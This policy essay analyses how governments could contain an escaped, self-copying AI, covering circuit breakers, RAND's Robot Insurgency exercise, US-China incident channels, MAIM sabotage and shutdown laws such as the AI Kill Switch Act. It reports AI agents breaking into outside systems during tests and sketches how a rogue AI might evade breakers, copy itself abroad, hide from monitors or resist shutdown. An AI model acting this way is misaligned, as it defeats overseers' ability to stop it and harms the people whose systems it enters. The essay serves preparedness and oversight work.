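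A breaker can also make an emergency worse. In January 2016 China introduced one that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7 per cent fall. Investors rushed to sell before it triggered, and the regulator suspended it after it had closed the markets twice in four days. An AI that knew the threshold might similarly rush to copy itself out before the breaker triggered, or it might stay just below the threshold. A hostile state or criminal might set off false alarms, either to cause a shutdown or to teach officials to ignore the system. Even without an attacker, one faulty command could reach many machines. Grey and Segerie recount that in 2024 a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights, cancelled operations and caused more than $5 billion in damage.

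Gruetzemacher accepts much of this. He recommends circuit breakers mainly for accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to follow, where a pause may be enough to end the problem. Against an AI that resists, he prefers a series of deliberate, escalating steps, each authorised at a higher level than the last and kept in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone. He considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for shutting down power or other critical infrastructure, except perhaps triggers with extreme thresholds, in case people can no longer give the order.

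The ladder is slowest where speed may matter most. Gruetzemacher himself describes a brief period in which a capable AI has just escaped and still depends on computers that the authorities could identify. Getting a series of approvals could take up that whole period. One answer is to delegate the lower steps in advance and keep the higher ones for political leaders. Software could pause a suspicious agent automatically. OpenAI's new rule, under which work pauses if staff don't resolve an alert, is an example. A duty officer could isolate a group of servers for a day, but only a head of government could cut off a region's networks.

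These cheap steps work best before the weights have left the developer. Gruetzemacher wants breakers that disconnect a system by default if tampered with, which would make it harder for an AI to disable one. But that helps only on machines whose owners have installed a breaker. Delegated authority can shorten the wait for an order against a copy on a stranger's server, but investigators still have to find the server.

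## Would governments agree on what they faced and act together?

A government could find the server and still not know who was behind the attack. If its power grid were failing, it might suspect a rival state, terrorists or an AI that nobody controlled, and each would call for a different response. Companies and foreign countries would also hold many of the machines involved, so even a well-informed government would have to persuade them to accept its account and act on it.

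### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes a two-hour RAND exercise that simulated such a crisis with people who might have to manage one. RAND ran the exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 people acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

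The first turn opens after attacks on self-driving cars, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks have killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and the intelligence agencies can't say who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attacks, have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories. The agents don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

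RAND counted 50 participants, of whom 17 were current or former US government officials, including seven at the most senior level. The rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. The fourth group consisted entirely of officials, while the third had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior.

What players wanted to do depended on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Response players favoured | Role of China |
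|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly, before the agents spread further | Essential partner |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking it to cooperate closely against an AI. Players in all four runs therefore wanted to work out faster who or what was behind an attack. They also looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included better defending critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

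Much of what players asked for didn't exist. They wanted to shut down the riskiest systems and leave the rest running, but didn't know which systems those were or whether the government could coordinate such a shutdown. They had no list of infrastructure to unplug, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They also wanted a team that could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI model, and a detailed plan written before the crisis, but said the country had not done the thinking that such a plan required. Their ideas for a counterattack ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. Some players would have encouraged civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the response needed. Many thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively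 to agents so widespread.

A tabletop exercise like this is good at exposing conflicting plans and questions that officials can't answer. A few runs are enough to show that nobody has a list of which systems to disconnect, and the finding is more convincing because such different groups ran into the same gaps. But an exercise can't show how likely a crisis is or how well a response would work, because its designers decide what the AI can do. RAND also gave its players the correct attribution after a week, so they didn't have to work it out or convince a sceptical president. This probably made agreement look easier than it would be.

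In another way, the scenario was too hard to tell us much about early containment, because the rogue AI was already everywhere by the time players knew they faced one. Nobody played China, so the exercise didn't test the players' hope for Chinese help. Smith and colleagues present the results as an initial view and suggest future runs in which players have rapid attribution or a ready-made plan, to help show how much difference these make.

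### Whose attack is it?

Tracing an attack to a particular model may require evidence from more than one party. In July, Hugging Face and OpenAI had to compare private files to confirm whose agents were responsible, and both had good reasons to do so. Two rival intelligence services might have the same kind of evidence but refuse to share it with each other.

Showing that nobody is directing an AI is harder still, because investigators would have to rule out secret orders. Identifying the model wouldn't settle this, since Chinese companies publish the weights of many strong models. An American agency might trace an attack to a Chinese model that a criminal in Europe was directing, or that nobody was directing. Chinese investigators who traced an attack to an American company's secret model would have more reason for suspicion, since outsiders aren't supposed to have it.

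An attacker can also plant misleading evidence. In 2018 Russian military hackers disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea with a program that contained false signs of North Korean authorship. Security researchers recognized the signs as false within weeks. A rogue AI could benefit greatly from a similar deception, because governments that blame each other are unlikely to search for it together.

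Some measures are worth taking whoever is responsible, such as isolating an infected data centre, but nearly all of these are defensive and domestic. Sharing evidence with China matters most if the attacker is a rogue AI, but would do the most damage if the attacker is China. Officials who weren't sure which they faced would probably delay sharing it, giving a rogue AI more time to spread.

### Rival agencies and indispensable companies

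Agencies within one government may disagree about how to respond to a rogue AI. If investigators found a copy, an intelligence service might want to watch it in the hope of finding others. A military cyber command might want to destroy it at once, and the police might want to preserve it as evidence. A similar conflict arose in 2008 over an online forum that the CIA and the Saudi government had set up to monitor extremists. American military hackers shut it down despite the CIA's objections, accidentally disrupting more than 300 servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas.

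Waiting would let an AI that copied itself spread further. If the number of copies doubled every five days, watching one copy for ten days would let the total grow fourfold. That might be worthwhile if it revealed most of the other copies, but someone with authority over all the agencies would have to decide.

Washington similarly divides responsibility for AI relations with China. The Treasury leads the AI talks, the Commerce Department controls chip exports and the military has its own crisis talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent played down differences with the Commerce Secretary over chip restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. Such disagreement is ordinary and isn't evidence that the departments would fail in an emergency, but it does mean Beijing could hear from several American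 officials with different priorities.

Governments would also need companies to agree with them. RAND's players noted that most AI expertise is in the private sector, and the company whose secret model had gone rogue would probably understand it best. That company would also have reasons to deny that its model was responsible, or to argue that a shutdown was unnecessary. A competitor could check these claims, but the company would be reluctant to share the model's weights with it.

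Smith and colleagues point out that many robots in the United States may be imports, so shutting them down could require help from foreign manufacturers. In the scenario's first week, this could have meant asking Chinese companies to disable machines in American cities while the White House was wondering whether China had started a war.

### The price of switching off

A government that knew exactly what to switch off might still hesitate. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect this reluctance to grow. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that as companies rely on AI for more of their work, people will lose the skills to do it themselves, until stopping the systems would cut off people's livelihoods. Armed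 forces would also hesitate, because a military that disconnected its AI would be weaker than one that didn't.

Ordinary faults give some idea of the disruption a shutdown would cause. In October 2025 a failure at Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted apps, British banks and the UK tax authority's website for much of a day. A shutdown to contain an AI could last much longer, since officials would have to verify that no working copies remained. Everyone would also see the harm it caused, but not the disaster it prevented. RAND's players wanted estimates of the side effects before recommending emergency measures. Governments could prepare such estimates in advance and limit the disruption by keeping manual backups.

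Rivalry adds another cost, because a country that shuts down its data centres falls behind one that leaves them running. A simple model shows how this affects cooperation. Suppose that containment works only if two countries both shut down their infected systems. Each would then avoid a loss *B*. A shutdown costs each country *c*, and a country that acts alone suffers a further loss *g* because its rival gains an advantage. If *p* is the chance that the other country will act, joining in is worthwhile when:

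p × B > c + (1 − p) × g

which is the same as:

p > (c + g) ÷ (B + g)

Let *B* be 100 and *c*, the harm from the shutdown, be 10. If falling behind does no harm (*g* = 0), a country needs only 10 per cent confidence that its rival will act. If *g* is 50, it needs 40 per cent, and if *c* is also 50, it needs 67 per cent. Targeted shutdowns that do little harm therefore make cooperation easier, because countries can take part without trusting each other much. The model leaves out any temporary gain from staying online while the rival shuts down, which would make cooperation harder.

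### Copies abroad

One country's refusal could undo everyone else's work. Suppose an AI has 100 copies, the number doubles every five days, and ten of the copies are in a country that won't help. Elsewhere, the authorities find and remove 90 per cent of the copies every five days.

| Copies in | Start | Day 5 | Day 10 | Day 15 | Day 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating countries | 90 | 18 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
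| Country that refuses | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| Total | 100 | 38 | 44 | 81 | 160 |

The campaign starts well, but within 20 days there are more copies than at the beginning. The real outcome would depend on how many suitable chips the uncooperative country had. A country with few AI chips might not be able to run 160 copies, whereas one with a large AI industry could run many thousands, so China's cooperation matters far more than most other countries'.

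AI agents have already crossed borders on a small scale. In June 2026, an OpenAI model in an internal training and evaluation exercise entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. OpenAI could stop the model without Australian help, but if the model had left a working copy of itself in Australia, the Australian authorities would normally have been responsible for removing it.

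A government could instead attack foreign servers without asking the host country. In 2016, when US Cyber Command was preparing to delete Islamic State propaganda from computers abroad, American officials disagreed about whether to warn the host countries first. A warning might leak, but an unannounced attack could anger an ally and end its help with other investigations. A government trying to contain a rogue AI would probably need help from the same country again to remove the next copy.

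### A state that hides its own accident

The government best placed to help contain a rogue AI might also have the strongest reasons to hide it. If a state lost control of its own AI, admitting it could bring demands for compensation, reveal a secret programme or invite retaliation. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat and did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992.

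The Soviet Union kept the Chernobyl explosion of April 1986 secret for less than three days, because radiation set off alarms at a Swedish nuclear plant. Anyone with the right instruments could measure the fallout. An escaped AI might not reveal its origin as clearly, and a government might stay silent in the hope of removing the copies before anyone else noticed. The government might also be unaware of the escape if the developer had told nobody.

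After Chernobyl, governments took only five months to agree on a convention that requires early notification of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. An AI agreement with the same exception would not cover military projects, which states would have the strongest reasons to keep quiet about.

### Would states sabotage each other's AI?

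Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think fear of foreign attack could deter states from building dangerous AI. A rival's project threatens other states because the rival could lose control of the AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate them. Threatened states would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished. Knowing this, each state would avoid racing ahead. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

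The sabotage could escalate from spying to covert damage to training, then to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supplies, and finally to missile strikes or threats against other targets. Hendrycks and colleagues consider defence impractical. A large underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, cost hundreds of billions of dollars and still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make the steps of escalation clear in advance, put data centres far from cities and allow inspections, to keep sabotage from turning into war.

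This readiness could help contain an AI that was still inside its data centre. Foreign spies might notice trouble that the developer had missed or concealed. A state that feared sabotage would have a reason to accept inspectors, and its rivals would have ways to disable the site. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention "joint off-switches", which several states would control together, but they don't explain how these would work.

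MAIM would be much less useful once copies of the AI had escaped. There might be no large site to attack, and threatening a government would not restrain an AI that the government no longer controlled. Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MAIM, write that if one powerful system gets loose, "there may be no wrestling back control".

The same readiness could make joint containment harder. Under MAIM, a state can expect an attack if any rival considers its project an unacceptable risk. A government that reported losing control of an AI, even briefly, would give rivals evidence of such a risk, so it might keep quiet when foreign help would be most useful. Covert sabotage would also confuse the investigation. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training is unpredictable enough to hide many cyberattacks, so engineers who saw a model behaving strangely might not know whether it had gone rogue or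 a foreign service had damaged it. An attack on the data centre could then destroy the logs needed to trace where the AI had copied itself.

Governments could also lose control of their cyberweapons. The WannaCry worm of 2017 spread with the help of a hacking tool that the National Security Agency had built and unknown hackers had published.

MAIM probably makes states more careful before an escape and more secretive after one. States could reduce that secrecy by promising not to attack a project whose owner promptly reported an accident and let others check the response, though a frightened rival would still have to believe the report was complete.

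### What exists between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China began working towards an emergency channel for AI in 2023, but their first attempt went badly. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) cites four people who attended talks in Switzerland in 2024. They said the Chinese delegation treated American concerns about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally regard American proposals for limits as "a trap". In November 2024, the two countries did agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

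Sullivan says the Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the dialogue until Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the US and Chinese governments in spring 2026. In September, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng proposed a notification system for AI incidents that threatened national security. According to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, it could cover rogue AI detected anywhere in the world and actions by an autonomous system that the other side might mistake for an attack. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) identified mistrust as one of the main obstacles.

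Presidents Trump and Xi approved the idea days later. The White House and China's State Council announced a channel for AI incidents in nearly matching statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, although China's one-page statement gave few details. A military working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

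By late 2026 the two governments had agreed to create an AI channel, but the public terms left out most of what it would need to work. On 17 November EconoTimes reported that neither government had said who would staff it, which incidents they would report or what should happen after an alert. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next AI dialogue was due on 27 November.

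Whether the channel can help at an early stage will depend on the threshold for reporting. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo suggested that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Triolo's trigger could produce a warning while an AI had only a few copies, but an AI that spread quietly might never cause the kind of harm Chan described and so might never be reported.

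Triolo added that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. Without them, Washington could learn of an escape from the newspapers and have little to tell Beijing. Even if companies reported incidents, officials would have to decide how much to share with the other side. Chan thought cooperation might start with technical information that revealed nothing sensitive. One government could, for instance, provide a digital fingerprint of a missing model's file, and the other could search its own machines for an identical file without learning how the model worked. But even a slight change to the file would change the fingerprint, so finding no match would be weak evidence that the model wasn't there.

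Bessent said in an interview that Trump and Xi had also agreed, at their November meeting in Shenzhen, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. If both countries kept to this, an AI's attack would be less likely to set off an automatic counterattack. But no written statement from the meeting included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the same interview, Bessent called American technological leadership the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that he said were being used in cyberattacks. His government had tightened chip restrictions on China that week. Bessent had acknowledged these mixed motives in a speech on 10 November, saying that the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences (quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation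 and competition* (2026)).

### Could a shared threat align rivals?

People who expect rivals to cooperate point out that no government gains from an AI that obeys nobody. Similarly, RAND's players in all four runs considered international cooperation vital, including with China, once they knew the attacker was a rogue AI. They also wanted a back channel to Beijing in place beforehand.

Supporters also cite the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War, as Christopher LaRoche did in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The two governments set up a hotline in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, President Johnson used it to explain that American aircraft were going to help a damaged US ship, so that Moscow wouldn't misread their purpose. In 1971 the two countries promised to tell each other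 immediately about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war. An AI channel would need to provide a similar kind of warning.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Nonproliferation Treaty as a case of great powers uniting to keep nuclear material from terrorists. Their other arms control examples are the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences and the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights. These examples are less encouraging than they look. The Nonproliferation Treaty mainly aimed to stop more states from getting nuclear weapons. The United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002 and Open Skies in 2020, and Russia left Open Skies a year later.

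Eradicating smallpox is a closer parallel to removing every copy of an AI, because the virus had to disappear from every country. The Soviet Union proposed the campaign in 1958 and donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and an American doctor led the intensive phase from 1967. Both superpowers kept working on it through the Vietnam War, and the last natural case occurred in 1977. But smallpox was easy to recognise and did not change its behaviour to avoid doctors. It also gave neither side the economic and military advantages that AI gives both. A rogue AI could also spread in weeks.

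Most of these arrangements took months or years to negotiate, and some followed a serious scare. They suggest that rivals can build a channel in advance, but are weaker evidence that the rivals would trust it in a crisis. China declined to use one in February 2023, when the Pentagon requested a call between the two countries' defence ministers after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

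Containing a rogue AI might not need as much trust as arms control, though. If the Americans warned a Chinese official that copies were running in a particular data centre, he would have a reason to remove them even if he distrusted the Americans, since a rogue AI in China would endanger China too. He would mainly worry that the warning was a trick to make China shut down useful computers or reveal where they were. He could resolve much of that worry by checking the machines himself, provided the warning told him what to look for.

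## Who has the legal power and the plans to shut a rogue AI down?

An official who knew which data centre a rogue AI was running in would still need the legal power to shut it down. As of early December 2026, the United States and Britain had no law designed for that purpose. The European Union could order a model off its market. China had wide powers over networks but only general plans for AI emergencies.

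### What American officials could use now

The government can ask a developer to stop a model, and the developer would often agree. OpenAI shut down its agents in July without an order. If a company refused, or if the model were running on someone else's machines, officials would have to rely on laws that Congress passed for other purposes.

| Power | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Search warrant | Seizing a server, or remotely searching hacked computers in many districts at once | A judge must expect to find evidence of a crime |
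| Export controls | Barring foreigners from using a model | Americans can keep using it |
| Supply-chain designation | Barring defence contractors from a company's technology | The model keeps running for everyone else |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Freezing property and blocking payments | The threat must come largely from abroad |
| Communications Act of 1934 | Closing wired communications facilities | The president must proclaim a war or threat of war |
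| Federal Power Act | Emergency orders to protect the electricity grid | Its purpose is to keep the power on |

Each limit could matter in a real case. Hacking laws were written for people who break in intentionally, so it is unsettled whether an attack that nobody directed is a crime. An AI that an American company built and lost control of might not count as a foreign threat. Lawyers also disagree about whether the 1934 law, which Congress wrote for telephones and telegraphs, covers the internet.

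The Commerce Department used one of these powers in June 2026, when it restricted foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to Anthropic, officials had heard that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reported that Anthropic cut off everyone because it couldn't check its users' nationality in real time. The department lifted the controls later that month.

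Officials took two leading models away from the public without a new law, by ordering that foreign users be barred. Americans lost access only because the company's identity checks were weak. This kind of order doesn't stop a developer from running a model itself, so it could fail to stop an agent that had gone rogue in the developer's own data centre.

An executive order that President Trump signed the same month set up a channel for developers to show the government new models before release, but it did not fill the gap. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump signs executive order establishing AI cybersecurity and frontier model framework* stresses that the scheme is voluntary. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites a clause confirming that the order authorises no compulsory licensing. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Trump rejected an earlier draft with a 90-day preview because he feared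 it would slow American companies. The final version has a 30-day preview. A preview might help officials recognise a model that later escaped, but it wouldn't entitle them to stop it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require large AI companies to keep a working way to stop their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face.

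The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, but exempts those that provide it only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would revise these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and every year after that.

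Any of four events outside structured testing could trigger an order:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator didn't intend, killing at least ten people or causing at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by getting unauthorised access to its own weights.

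Only one of these requires harm, so the government could step in while an AI was still weak. California's and New York's reporting laws, by contrast, mostly require reports only after death or injury. The drawback is vagueness, since many ordinary faults could count as pursuing an unintended goal.

The Secretary, acting through the cybersecurity agency, would first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. They would have to determine that an incident "has occurred", so a strong suspicion would not be enough. The response must be proportionate. Under the bill, the agency would first consider slowing the system or limiting its users and computing power. It could then disable a particular capability, suspend the system or shut it down. It could also move essential work to a backup or an older version.

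After an order, the company would have to preserve the weights and records, tell users if practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which inspectors would check. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not reply within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

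Fines could reach $2 million a day for lacking a shutdown capability and $20 million a day for defying an order. Each day of defiance would cost a company that only just met the revenue test about two weeks' revenue. But a company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from its models would take in more than $20 million a day, so paying the fine might cost less than switching everything off. The government could ask a court to intervene, but that would take time. The bill also excuses technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them, so an off switch could stay broken for weeks without a penalty.

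*Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If it doesn't, he would have to reintroduce it, though by then he will be in the House Democratic leadership.

### Which copies the bill would miss

Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) presents the bill as an answer to the July attack, but the bill might not have applied, because the agents were taking a test and most of them ran on a model that OpenAI had never released. Broadband Breakfast understands the bill to cover only systems that companies offer to others, though the text applies that condition to the company and does not clearly apply it to each system. The government could also argue that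 the test exemption ended when the agents got out, because the bill defines one kind of testing, red-teaming, as taking place in a controlled environment. The sponsors could settle these questions before an emergency by stating that the bill covers internal models and any agent that leaves its test.

Copies outside the developer's control are a deeper problem. An order goes to the developer, which could obey it in full while a copy kept running on a rented server. Under the bill, the cloud company that owned the server would have duties only for covered systems it sold itself. Investigators would still need a warrant or foreign help.

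Open-weight models escape for the same reason, since their developers can't recall the published file. Many would also fall below the cost threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model, released in 2024, at about $5.6 million. Costs keep falling. Even at the slowest rate Barnett cites, matching a $100 million model would cost about $33 million a year later, so the agency would have to keep lowering the threshold.

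Authorities also need to know who should receive a shutdown order. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes registering AI agents so that people affected by an agent can find out who is responsible for it. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes a planned Stop Rogue AI Act, under which a federal standards body would develop ways to discover agents and verify who built them. A rogue AI wouldn't register itself truthfully, but it might stand out more if most legitimate agents were registered.

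A separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", WLRN reports, so officials could act before an incident. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a committee hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The bill's progress depends partly on a dispute about whether it should override state AI laws.

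Neither bill would authorise the drastic measures that might be needed against an AI that had spread widely. Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes. The mildest isolates particular systems, the next closes networks and denies the AI computing power, and the most severe shuts down electricity and factories despite catastrophic side effects. The Kill Switch Act mostly provides for the mildest class. For the others, a president would have to rely on emergency laws written for war or blackouts, and lawyers would probably still be arguing over whether those laws applied.

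### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other leaders as Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

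The force is reviewing how agencies learn of hacks, breaches and other AI failures, and how they could respond under their existing powers, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period ending on 12 February 2027. Its report is to cover AI's risks, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. According to Hindustan Times, the charter also raises the question of whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches.

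Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Michael is in charge of building a reporting system for the companies. The force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". However, participants discussed no new laws or rules at the first official meeting, and the companies' September accord with the White House is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

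Two Democrats in Congress criticised the plan. Lori Trahan said it lacked a lasting strategy with congressional authorisation, and Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or just publicity. Trahan's point matters in an emergency because a task force can't give itself powers that the law doesn't provide. Even without Congress, the force could list which official may use which existing law against which machines, and identify, before a crisis, where no official has the power to act. RAND's players had asked for that kind of plan in 2025. Neither Homeland Security nor Commerce is among the force's four leaders, although the two departments hold or would receive several of the relevant powers.

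Some in Congress want the military to prepare as well. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee in June proposed that the Pentagon run war games about advanced AI and write response plans. The plans would cover how the Pentagon would work with AI developers and the owners of computing clusters.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers that no American agency has. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test their models, and require them to address a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU, order the developer to withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

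These powers apply to products, so withdrawing a model from the European market stops customers there from using it but doesn't necessarily stop its developer from running it in Texas. The Commission also has to give the company a hearing. And an order to the developer, like an American one, wouldn't stop a stolen copy from running.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers the tests from which agents escaped in 2026. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that the Commission therefore has no authority over companies' internal tests. But the exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and the Commission could argue that this includes a test in which an agent broke into somebody else's website. The company could reply that it never meant to test anything there. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness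 in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) points out that the voluntary code accompanying the Act treats loss of control as one of four main risks. A developer that signed the code would therefore find it awkward to insist that an escape during testing was outside its scope.

### Britain

Britain has a well-regarded technical body but few powers over AI companies. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart. But *Signals in the Noise* (2026) notes that such institutes can't compel companies to give access or take action. Britain also had no effective system for reporting AI incidents in early 2026, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026).

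The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has pressed ministers to prepare for AI emergencies. Gruetzemacher cites its 2026 study by Shane, Moulange and Whittlestone, which examines gaps in how the government handles loss of control over AI. An earlier report from the centre, summarised in the law firm Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies*, proposed emergency powers to obtain information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to models in a crisis.

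In early 2026, ministers gave little sign that a plan existed. When a member of Parliament asked how the government coordinated its preparations for loss of control of AI, the junior technology minister Kanishka Narayan described research and said the government would legislate where evidence showed serious gaps (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*). Another minister, Dan Jarvis, said the 2025 National Risk Register treated AI as a chronic risk. That category is for slow-moving problems, but an escape would be an acute risk.

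In a severe emergency, ministers could use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets them make temporary regulations on almost any subject. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse after 30. But the event must threaten serious damage, for example to people's welfare or to energy supplies, so an AI that had quietly copied itself to three servers might not qualify.

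The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could help earlier. It would bring data centres under cyber rules and require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The version introduced in November 2025 would also let ministers direct the organisations it covers to take specific steps against a national security threat. Such a direction could apply to the machine's owner, whom the American bill does not cover.

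The political mood changed in late November 2026, after an attack using AI tools disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that AI might soon exceed people's ability to control it. He set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to seek an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*). The committee could quickly settle who makes decisions in an emergency, but it can't substitute for the missing legal powers.

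### China

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases among the dangers that require monitoring and prevention. Two months later, President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines that give companies more detail. According to Zhang and colleagues, the guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic monitoring of what goes into and comes out of a model. The response has four phases: prevention, early warning, rescue and recovery. China uses the same sequence for natural disasters, so local officials already know it. The committee's separate safety framework lists preventing loss of control as one of its principles.

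The state also has a clear power to cut connections. Under the Cybersecurity Law of 2016, authorities can restrict communications in a particular area during a major security incident, with the State Council's approval. They had done so before the law existed, when they cut most of Xinjiang off from the internet for about ten months after riots in 2009.

But a government that can cut off a region may still have no plan for finding one AI in it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's measures so far mostly target illegal content and ordinary security problems, and that preparation for catastrophe is still underdeveloped. They want regulators to require tests for dangerous abilities, with safeguards agreed in advance for each level of ability. Even that would work mainly as prevention, which they compare to fire-resistant building codes as opposed to fire escapes.

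### How much of RAND's advice have governments followed?

In July 2025, Somani and colleagues recommended that governments and companies make a long list of preparations. Some are partly in place, and most of those concern reporting.

| Recommendation | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agree on what loss of control means and how to detect it | An international report offers a definition, but laws and bills use others |
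| Improve tests for dangerous abilities | Tests are harder and more numerous, though models may behave differently in them |
| Share information and track computing power | The United States is building a reporting system; it proposed customer checks for cloud companies in 2024 |
| Consider mandatory incident reports | California and the EU require them, and New York will from January 2027 |
| Protect whistleblowers | California's law does; bills are pending in Congress |
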